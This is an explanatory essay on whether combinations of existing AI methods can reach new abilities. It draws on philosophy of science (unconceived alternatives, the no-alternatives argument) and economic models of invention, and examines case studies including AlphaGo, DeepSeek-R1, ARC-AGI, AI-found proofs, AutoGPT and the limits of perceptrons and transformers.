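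The harder problem in getting *s* near 0.95 is that new methods keep appearing. A fifty-first method adds 230,300 new sets of five, and nobody has tried any of them when the method is published. A claim that existing methods are insufficient covers last month's papers as well as those from 1986, so *s* for the whole collection may be low even if researchers have explored the old methods thoroughly.

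### The options that nobody has listed

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a closely related problem. Scientists often arrive at a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is safe only if they considered every serious rival. Kyle Stanford argues that they usually don't, and calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) describes Stanford's historical cases, which concern heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their offspring, and it did not occur to him that the hereditary material might cause both. August Weismann never conceived of a process that would leave a full copy of the hereditary information in every specialised cell. Both possibilities were serious, since later biologists accepted them. Stanford infers that today's scientists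 are probably overlooking serious alternatives too.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected that Stanford's evidence is about individuals. Darwin missed the idea, but other biologists found it fairly soon, and a modern field has many more people looking. Ruhmkorff adds the more damaging criticism that even if scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, it doesn't follow that there are always alternatives to notice. Stanford examined theories that scientists later replaced, so each of his cases was certain to contain an overlooked alternative, however rare such alternatives are in general.

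The same criticism applies to an argument that optimists about AI often make. They list occasions when a combination of known methods did something that experts had thought beyond it. The list may well show that researchers are slow to find combinations, which keeps *s* low and weakens the argument from failure. But by itself it gives no reason to think that a combination exists for the next task, because it can include only tasks for which one existed.

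Unlisted options also make probabilities hard to calculate. Probabilities must add up to one across all the possibilities, but the statistician George Barnard, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), denied that anyone can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. The philosopher Abner Shimony's answer was to add a "catchall" hypothesis covering everything nobody has thought of. But to use it in Bayes's theorem, we have to say how probable the evidence would be if the catchall were true. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, considered that question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future course of science.

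Salmon's way out was to compare only theories that someone has stated. Dividing Bayes's theorem for one theory by the same theorem for another gives

P(*T*<sub>1</sub> | *E*) / P(*T*<sub>2</sub> | *E*) = [P(*T*<sub>1</sub>) P(*E* | *T*<sub>1</sub>)] / [P(*T*<sub>2</sub>) P(*E* | *T*<sub>2</sub>)],

where *E* is the evidence, and the catchall has dropped out. This is a sensible way to decide between the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus, or between two designs for a robot. It is no help with an insufficiency claim, which is a claim about the catchall: it denies that there is anything useful in it.

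Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to one of the proposed combinations being enough, 30% to only an unproposed combination being enough, and 40% to no combination being enough. Researchers then test every proposal, and all of them fail. This eliminates the first 30%, so the probability that no combination is enough rises to 40/70, or 57%. Eliminating proposals cannot raise it further, however many there were. To finish at 95% from the same initial 40%, this person would have had to give unproposed combinations only about 2% at the start. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses similar arithmetic for scientific theories. If the catchall starts out as probable as the best theory, refuting every other theory on the list cannot raise the best theory's probability above about one half.

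The failure of the combinations people have proposed can be evidence about the ones nobody has proposed. If they all failed for the same reason, and that reason seems likely to affect any system made from the same parts, then the unproposed combinations are less likely to work too. Many failures with different causes would not have this effect. So a good explanation of a few failures supports a sceptic's case more than a long list of unexplained ones.

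### When does finding no alternative count as evidence?

Stanford's problem has a counterpart that favours the sceptic. Physicists trusted string theory for decades without experimental support, partly because nobody could find a satisfactory alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when this sort of trust is reasonable. They consider a theory that solves some problem, an unknown number of alternatives that would solve it too, and the fact that scientists have looked hard and found none of them. They call a theory adequate if it agrees with all observations, past and future. Their assumptions, in plain words, are these:

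1. Once we know how many alternatives there are, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists and their equipment, is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
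5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both possible, such that the smaller one makes the theory more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure more likely.

Given these, failure to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof rearranges P(adequate and failure) − P(adequate) × P(failure) into

½ Σ *d*<sub>j</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>k</sub> (*t*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>k</sub>)(*f*<sub>ij</sub> − *f*<sub>kj</sub>).

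Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that there are *i* alternatives, *d*<sub>j</sub> the probability of difficulty level *j*, *t*<sub>i</sub> the chance that the theory is adequate if there are *i* alternatives, and *f*<sub>ij</sub> the chance of failure given *i* alternatives and difficulty level *j*. Adequacy and failure are each at least as likely with the smaller of *i* and *k* alternatives as with the larger, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The fifth assumption ensures that at least one term is positive. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

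For AI, the unknown number is the number of sufficient combinations of existing methods. The insufficiency claim is that this number is zero. Failure to find a sufficient combination supports that claim for much the same reason, though the theorem doesn't show how strongly.

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that failure also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support it more strongly. Suppose that a sufficient combination exists with probability 50%, and that finding one is equally likely to be easy or hard. Five years of research would succeed with probability 0.9 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. The average value of *s* is then 0.5, and after one failed five-year period the probability that no such combination exists is 67%, as in the table. Continuing to use this average would give 95% after five failed periods.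 But the first failure makes it unlikely that a combination exists and is easy to find, so the main remaining possibilities are that none exists or that one exists and is hard to find. Further failures barely distinguish between these two, and the correct calculation reaches 95% only after 22 failed periods, or 110 years.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, points out that evidence counts as confirmation even if it raises a probability by a negligible amount, and argues that the theorem cannot guarantee more than that. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for a significant effect are plausible in a successful research field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists,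 since it cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without tests of its predictions. This objection matters less for AI, where people can build a combination and test it.

Dawid's appeal to a field's success is the best hope of getting numbers into the argument. Dawid and colleagues sketch the reasoning that if a research programme's theories keep surviving new tests, there were probably few alternatives to them, since otherwise it would be surprising that scientists had found the right ones. We can then start by assuming that a similar new theory also has few alternatives. They mention the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. From the 1980s particle physicists believed that nothing else could account for the data, so they strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it, which it did in 2012. The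 physicists did not put the same trust in any particular version of the mechanism.

The argument relies heavily on this record. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes Dawid and a co-author as requiring "at least two if not all three" of his arguments together. The third is that a theory unexpectedly explains things it wasn't designed to explain. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) gives the argument from past success less weight, treating it as basically sensible advice to look carefully at the history of science.

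The advice is sensible for AI too. But while repeated success in physics suggests that the winning theory had few rivals, repeated success in getting AI combinations to work suggests, if anything, that working combinations are common. A sceptic who wants to argue as the physicists do therefore needs a record of cases in which researchers concluded that no combination would work and were right.

### What does the best result so far imply?

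Economists have modelled invention as combining old ideas, and their models bear on how much better untried combinations might be. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares the process to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into something usable than by the ability to come up with new ones.

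*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of these are viable, they add 49 ideas to the stock, which makes 6,076 new pairs, which add about 61 more ideas, and so on. By the sixth round there are 153 million new pairs to test. If each test cost a million dollars, the entire output of the United States economy in 2020 would have paid for only 21 million of them. If AI research is anything like this, there will always be a vast number of combinations that nobody has tried, and not because anyone has judged them hopeless. But the 1% is an assumption, and the essay says clearly that nothing guarantees it, so the model cannot show that good combinations remain.

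Jones places ideas on a scale instead of dividing them into viable and useless. Each combination, or "recipe", has a productivity drawn at random from some distribution, and people use the best one found so far. His first theorem shows that after *K* independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*, almost regardless of the distribution, since each draw is equally likely to be the best.

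A long wait for a new record therefore doesn't mean that the possibilities are running out. After 1,000 random tests, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will bring no improvement. Yet if researchers have tested only 1,000 of the 2,118,760 sets of five, they have almost certainly not found the best one, and about 2,100 of the untested sets should, on average, be better than the best so far.

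How much better the best available set is depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. With a normal distribution, or bell curve, the highest score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *K*. With an exponential distribution it grows with the logarithm, and with a Pareto distribution, which has a much fatter tail, it grows as a power of *K*. Suppose the pass mark for some ability is twice the score expected from the best of 1,000 sets. If scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that any of the two million sets reaches the mark is about one in 10,000. If they follow an exponential distribution, the chance is about even. If they follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding a score falls with the inverse square of that score, well over a hundred sets should pass.

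So a sceptic who knew that the tail was thin could in principle test a tiny fraction of the combinations and be justified in near-certainty that none works. Jones gives the sceptic some support by arguing that thin tails fit the history of the economy. The yearly numbers of patents and publications have risen substantially, as his model requires if each new idea brings only a small gain. His model also counts against the optimist in another way, because growth continues in it through people adding ingredients. With a fixed list of 50, the number of recipes is finite and improvement eventually stops.

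But this evidence is about whole economies over a century, and it tells us little about the tail for five-part AI systems on one task. A sample of 1,000 scores doesn't help much either, because it contains almost no information about one-in-a-million draws. Jones also assumes that recipes succeed or fail independently, whereas two AI systems that share four of their five parts will often do about equally well. That similarity makes it easier to search near a good design, and it makes a thousand failures in one neighbourhood much weaker evidence about other neighbourhoods.

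## What has happened when known methods were combined?

Economic models of invention do not settle how much better a combination of AI methods is likely to perform than its parts. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind announced in January 2016, is a good case to start with because its designers measured how well it played with some of its components removed.

### AlphaGo

A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula. That method also worked for checkers and Othello, but not for Go (IEEE Spectrum, 2014). A Go player chooses among about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good scoring formula for Go.

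*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) got around both problems with methods that were already published. Monte Carlo tree search, from 2006, judges a position by playing many fast games from it to the end, and concentrates on the moves that have gone well so far. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s and transformed image recognition in 2012. Reinforcement learning through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, had produced a master-level backgammon program by 1994.

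AlphaGo's policy network learned from about 30 million positions to predict strong human players' moves, and got 57% of them right. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to win more often. The value network learned from the improved copy's games to estimate who will win from a given position. During the search, the program follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the move's average result so far, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the original policy network gives the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high *P* early, and their results matter more as the bonus shrinks with each try. On reaching a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one game played quickly to the end from there.

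Forecasts for Go varied widely. A 1997 article in the Times, quoted in *Notch one more for computers*, suggested it might take a hundred years or longer. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, guessed about ten years, which was nearly right. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who invented Monte Carlo tree search, also guessed "maybe ten years" for beating a professional without a head start, but added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo did it in October 2015, beating the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed this to be at least a decade away, but two of the three works they cite date from 2000 and 2002, when that belief was correct. Coulom's guess was far off, but it was about timing, and he did not say that known methods would never be enough.

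The team ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo and other programs and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without the fast games | 2177 |
| Without the policy network (simple patterns instead) | 2077 |
| *Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program* | *1929* |
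| Search with the value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1517 |
| Search with the fast games only | 1457 |

Every version with two of the three components outranks Crazy Stone, but no version with only one does, so testing the components separately would have shown no improvement over the programs already on sale.

Someone who had tested the methods in pairs could have forecast the full program's strength quite well. The starting point is search with fast games only, which is roughly how older programs worked. Adding the value network to it gains 620 points, and adding the policy network instead gains 959. If the two gains simply added up, the full program would have reached 3036, slightly more than the 2890 it did reach. But nobody could have tested these pairs much earlier, because the networks weren't good enough. The best previous network of this kind, trained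 only on human games, had won 11% of its games against an open-source program called Pachi. After self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won 85% with no search at all.

A component's strength on its own was also a poor guide to how much it helped the combined system. The policy network trained by playing against itself beat the one trained on human moves more than 80% of the time, yet AlphaGo played better with the weaker network. Silver and colleagues presume that human moves are more varied and give the search more options to explore. They also tried a larger network that examined each position in eight orientations. It won 69% of its games against the standard network when neither used search, but only 5% inside AlphaGo, because it took more than eleven times as long to process each position.

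It would be hard to name a new basic idea in AlphaGo, though building it took a lot of engineering. The value network at first memorised the outcomes of human games, and it stopped only when the team generated 30 million games and trained it on a single position from each. Silver and colleagues call their search algorithm new, and it was new in that nobody had combined these networks with search in quite that way before.

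### Reasoning models

Minerva had combined a language model with written-out steps in 2022, and later models added reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but said little about how it worked. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published the following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how to train such a model. The method combined a month-old language model, chain-of-thought prompting from 2022, and a 2024 simplification of a 2017 learning algorithm.

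The recipe is short. The model writes 16 answers to a question, a simple program checks which final answers are right, and each answer gets the score

(its reward − the average reward of the 16) / (the standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If four of the 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones.

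If all 16 answers are wrong, there is no right answer to favor over the others, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's model initially scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math contest. On a question with that chance of success, 16 attempts include at least one right answer 93% of the time. If the chance were one in a thousand, they would do so less than 2% of the time. The same reinforcement learning would have seemed not to work on a much weaker model.

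Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model gave its most common answer over 16 attempts. The starting model had already been exposed to some reasoning, since DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web data it was trained on.

Adding more methods did not always help. DeepSeek's next version was first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and scored 59.0% on AIME. More training raised the score to 79.8% in the final model. Someone who stopped at the intermediate version would have concluded that examples and reinforcement learning don't work well together. The final model was much better than the first at ordinary conversation but somewhat worse at graduate-level science questions, scoring 71.5% against the first model's 75.8%.

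DeepSeek also reported two failures, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes and explains. One was rewarding individual reasoning steps, because it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the method at the centre of AlphaGo, because DeepSeek could not train a good enough network to guide it. Eight months later, *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search while training a small model. Fifty extra training steps with tree search gave an average of 62.95% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.78% for 325 extra steps without it. Tree search can therefore be combined usefully with a language model, but the gain is modest, and a result from a 1.5-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek gave up too soon on one with 671 billion.

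In another comparison, the results of reinforcement learning also depended on model size. Reinforcement learning took a 32-billion-parameter model to 47.0% on the AIME, while a model of the same size that learned from the large model's written answers got 72.6%. A laboratory that could run only the smaller experiment would have rated reinforcement learning much lower.

### Chollet's test

The best-known doubts about language models in this period came from the AI researcher François Chollet. In 2019 he published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet regards a language model as a store of small programs learned from human text. In his view, the model retrieves the program that fits the prompt, so it can become skilled at anything it has enough data for, but it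 can't assemble a new program for a new kind of task. The ARC-AGI-1 scores seemed to support this view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while crude programs that tried one rule after another had scored up to 50%.

On 20 December 2024 he announced in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's new reasoning model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. The higher-scoring version cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would charge about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training.

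Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He also thought it confirmed his view that "further progress is about new ideas", because making GPT-4 larger would never have produced it. He suggested, while making clear that he was speculating, that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, with another model judging them, and that it had learned from reasoning labelled by human experts. A month later DeepSeek achieved large gains in reasoning without such a search or expert-labelled reasoning, so neither was necessary for such gains, even if o3 used both.

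Chollet was right that size alone had brought little, but people could build systems with GPT-4o that scored well above the 5%. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reproduces ARC Prize's list of results, which includes a score of 43.0% for Ryan Greenblatt in June 2024, six months before o3. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, refined them and kept the ones that fitted the examples. Chollet expected something like this to work. In October 2024 ARC Prize published a post on how to beat the test by combining deep learning with program synthesis (having a computer write programs). Chollet's doubts were about language models by themselves, and people who quoted him in support of a broader claim went further than he did.

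Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, was less impressed by the year's results. The test was supposed to reward learning from a few examples with little computing, but the successful systems had multiplied the examples artificially and generated huge numbers of guesses. This is a fair objection to calling the scores proof of abstract reasoning, though a prediction that the scores would stay low would still have been wrong.

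Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 contest on that version, which had strict limits on computing, was 24%. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The entry uses an openly available language model, shrunk to fit the permitted hardware, to run several agents that write and test programs. Another agent then revises their answers. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

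ARC Prize launched a third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. By December the best score under the organisers' standard conditions was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

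Whether reasoning models needed a new idea depends on how one ranks ideas. ARC Prize (2025) put them on a par with the invention of language models. If we judge ideas by their kind rather than their consequences, as Constantin did, rewarding a language model for right answers is a small step from what researchers had been doing since 2017. It worked surprisingly well once the model was good enough.

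### Mathematics

Research problems, unlike AIME questions, have no known answer to check against, but a computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that dates from 2013. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with a language model and the reinforcement learning of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor from 2017. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took the computers up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

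At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, which came sooner than many forecasters had expected. Both systems were language models that reasoned in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limits. They scored higher than the 2024 system, which had more parts, including a proof checker. The 2025 results showed that a language model can do Olympiad mathematics without a proof checker, although a year earlier it would have been natural to conclude that it needed one.

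Lean became important again when proofs grew too long for people to read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, roughly a century of work for one agent. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) records that the communities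 certified it as correct the next day.

A proof checker such as Lean makes it practical to use thousands of agents without having to trust any one of them. Lean rejects faulty steps, so agents can safely build on any step it accepts. The checker also gives reinforcement learning a reward that is hard to cheat.

People still contributed a good deal. They chose the problems, which mathematicians had already stated exactly. Alpöge says he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). How much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

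It is harder to tell whether the AI systems contained a new idea. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how the model that found it was trained, and neither company publishes full training recipes for its leading models. Outsiders also have no table like AlphaGo's, so they can't tell how much using more agents helped or how one agent would have done with more time. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers see the same abilities at work in these proofs as in their games, such as planning, memory and exploration. That fits the view that existing methods were enough, but it describes what the systems did, not how they were built. Both proofs refute the claim that AI would not do such things by 2026, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the methods published by 2024 would not do them.

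### The agents of 2023

AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, also looked promising. The user gave it a goal in plain English. GPT-4, then two weeks old, broke the goal into tasks and chose an action, such as searching the web or writing a file. The software carried out the action, stored the result in a searchable memory and prompted GPT-4 for the next action. The parts all existed already, and researchers had published the loop of reasoning and acting in 2022. Within weeks more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering.

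AutoGPT mostly did not work. It repeated itself, lost track of what it had done and ran up bills. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested it on practical questions that need several steps, on which people scored 92%. AutoGPT answered about 14% of the easiest questions and fewer than 1% of the medium-difficulty ones. GPT-4, the model it was built on, answered between 2% and 3% of the medium-difficulty questions without any tools, so the combination did worse on them than the model alone. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called the model might be to blame.

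Much of this is because errors compound over long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins everything, the task succeeds with probability *p*<sup>50</sup>. That is 8% when *p* is 0.95, 61% when it is 0.99 and 95% when it is 0.999. An agent that notices its mistakes will do better, but noticing them also depends on the model. A fairly small improvement in the model can therefore turn a useless agent into a reliable one without any change to the agent's design.

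Later agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which programmers use every day, keep AutoGPT's basic loop. Their models are much better, but developers have also trained those models to use tools and improved the software around them. To separate the effects of these changes, one would want to run old software with new models and new software with old models. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. Its organisers test models both with a minimal standard program and with the model developer's own memory system, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

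| Model (2026) | Standard program | Developer's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | below 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the second from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal. If the standard program stayed much the same through the year, better models account for the rise from under 1% to 70%. The software added another 30 to 48 points. With good memory management, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score with the standard program.

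Software alone had done less for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines, but did badly at the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. It then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Particle News reported that a custom program from Duke University raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%.

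So AutoGPT's failure was good evidence that GPT-4 in that software could not do long tasks, but very poor evidence about the design. Some people at the time concluded from it that autonomous agents in general would not work. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 made a milder mistake of the same kind when they expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it solved. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

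Some failed combinations might not work even with a better model. Rewarding individual steps failed at DeepSeek partly because nobody could define what counted as a step, and a larger model would not obviously fix that.

### Which combinations get remembered

We can't infer a general success rate from the three successes among these four cases, because the cases are well known for their memorable outcomes. Researchers seldom write up combinations that had no effect. DeepSeek's account of its failures is unusual enough that a study of how research proceeds uses it as an example. AutoGPT's failure is on record only because so many people had tried it.

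The successes also all came on tasks where a program can check the result, which is not true of many tasks. A program can tell who won a game of Go, whether a contest answer is right and whether a Lean proof is valid, so a system can practise millions of times without a human judge. DeepSeek's researchers thought that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and admitted that they had no such checker for tasks such as writing. AutoGPT's users often gave it goals, such as researching a market, for which no program could check the result. A sceptic could accept all three successes and still doubt that the same methods will work where no good check exists.

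Public contests give a better picture of failures because they count every entry. The 2025 ARC contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and none scored above 24%. Even after so many low-scoring attempts, four teams passed 85% a year later. They had better open language models to build on, so at least some of their combinations could not have been assembled in 2025. Success was still rare among the 98,208 entries that 8,466 teams submitted to the 2026 contests on the second and third tests, and people who hear about the winning systems will hear almost nothing about the rest.

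## Can proving the limits of one method settle what a combination can do?

A mathematical proof that no combination of existing methods could do some task would settle the matter, because a proof covers every system of a given kind, including those nobody has built. Thousands of failed contest entries cannot rule out success for the next one. A proof would also be firmer than Constantin's argument from Bayesian networks, which started from what researchers did not yet know how to do.

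The proofs that people cite usually show only that no member of a defined class of systems can do the task. Whether the limit extends to combinations depends on whether joining members of the class always gives another member, a property mathematicians call closure. Even numbers are closed under addition, so adding them never gives 7. But adding two odd numbers gives an even one, so 3 + 5 is divisible by four even though no odd number is.

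### One threshold unit, and three

The standard example in AI is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A threshold unit, the early form of artificial neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so *t* > 0.
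- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> < *t*.

The middle two conditions require *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> to be at least 2*t*, which is more than *t* because *t* is positive. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions.

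Three threshold units can compute exclusive or (XOR). Units A and B both take the two inputs with weights of 1, but A has a threshold of 1 and B a threshold of 2. The output unit takes A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 1.

| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

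The proof still applies to each of the three units, but not to the network, because a network of threshold units is not a threshold unit.

Adding layers does not always help. If the units have no thresholds and only pass on a weighted sum plus a constant, a thousand layers of them can compute nothing that a single layer can't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Any function *f* computed this way satisfies *f*(0,0) + *f*(1,1) = *f*(0,1) + *f*(1,0). XOR does not, since its left side is 0 and its right side is 2, so no stack of these units can compute it. This is a good reason to give up on stacking these units, but not on stacking in general.

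### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, including XOR. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert knew this when they wrote *Perceptrons* (1969), though the book is often wrongly said to prove that neural networks cannot compute XOR.

Minsky and Papert's theorems are about a machine that examines an image through many detectors and takes a weighted vote. Each detector can compute anything about the points it covers, but it may not cover all of them. They proved that the machine cannot determine whether the number of black points is odd unless at least one detector covers every point. (XOR is the case with two points.) They also proved that to determine whether a figure is connected, the detectors have to cover more and more points as the image grows.

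The proof about odd numbers averages the machine's vote over all rearrangements of the image. The positions of the black points don't matter, so the averaged machine still gives the right answer, and its vote depends only on *m*, the number of black points. If each detector depends on at most *k* points, this vote is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. As *m* rises from 0 to *n*, the number of points in the image, the vote must cross the threshold at every step, which makes *n* crossings. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

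That result still stands, but their opinion of networks with more layers was a guess. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they discussed machines whose detectors are themselves threshold units. They admitted that almost nothing was known about what these could compute, but wrote, "We believe that it can do little more than can a low order perceptron", meaning one whose detectors each depend on few points. The XOR network above also has threshold units as detectors, and its design works for any number of points. With *n* points, it has *n* hidden units with thresholds from 1 to *n* and weights that alternate between 1 and −1. If *m* points are black, the first *m* units fire, and their weighted total is 1 if *m* is odd and 0 if it is even. So the guess was wrong about their own main example. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every hidden unit takes the whole image as input.

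In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors, would fail to scale up. They expected training to get stuck in poor solutions, need extremely large weights or take too long. These worries were sensible, since good weights can exist without anyone being able to find them. But they had no theorem here either, and AlphaGo's networks and today's language models all learn by gradient descent.

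### Transformers that write down their steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it answers immediately, it therefore gets a fixed number of rounds of computation, however long the question is. Theorists have shown that whatever it can do in this way lies inside a class of problems called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, where each layer may contain a great many components working at once and each component can take a majority vote of its inputs. Such circuits are good at work that divides into parallel parts, such as adding a long list of numbers. They almost certainly cannot follow a long chain in which every link depends on the one before. ("Almost certainly" because this relies on conjectures that most theorists accept but nobody has proved.)

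*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how a transformer's abilities change when it writes intermediate steps before it answers. One example problem is to decide, from a list of one-way streets, whether it is possible to drive from A to B.

| Steps written, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve | One-way streets |
|---|---|---|
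| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> | No |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory (about log *n*) | No |
| Proportional to *n* | At least every problem that a device with a fixed number of internal states can solve | Not settled |
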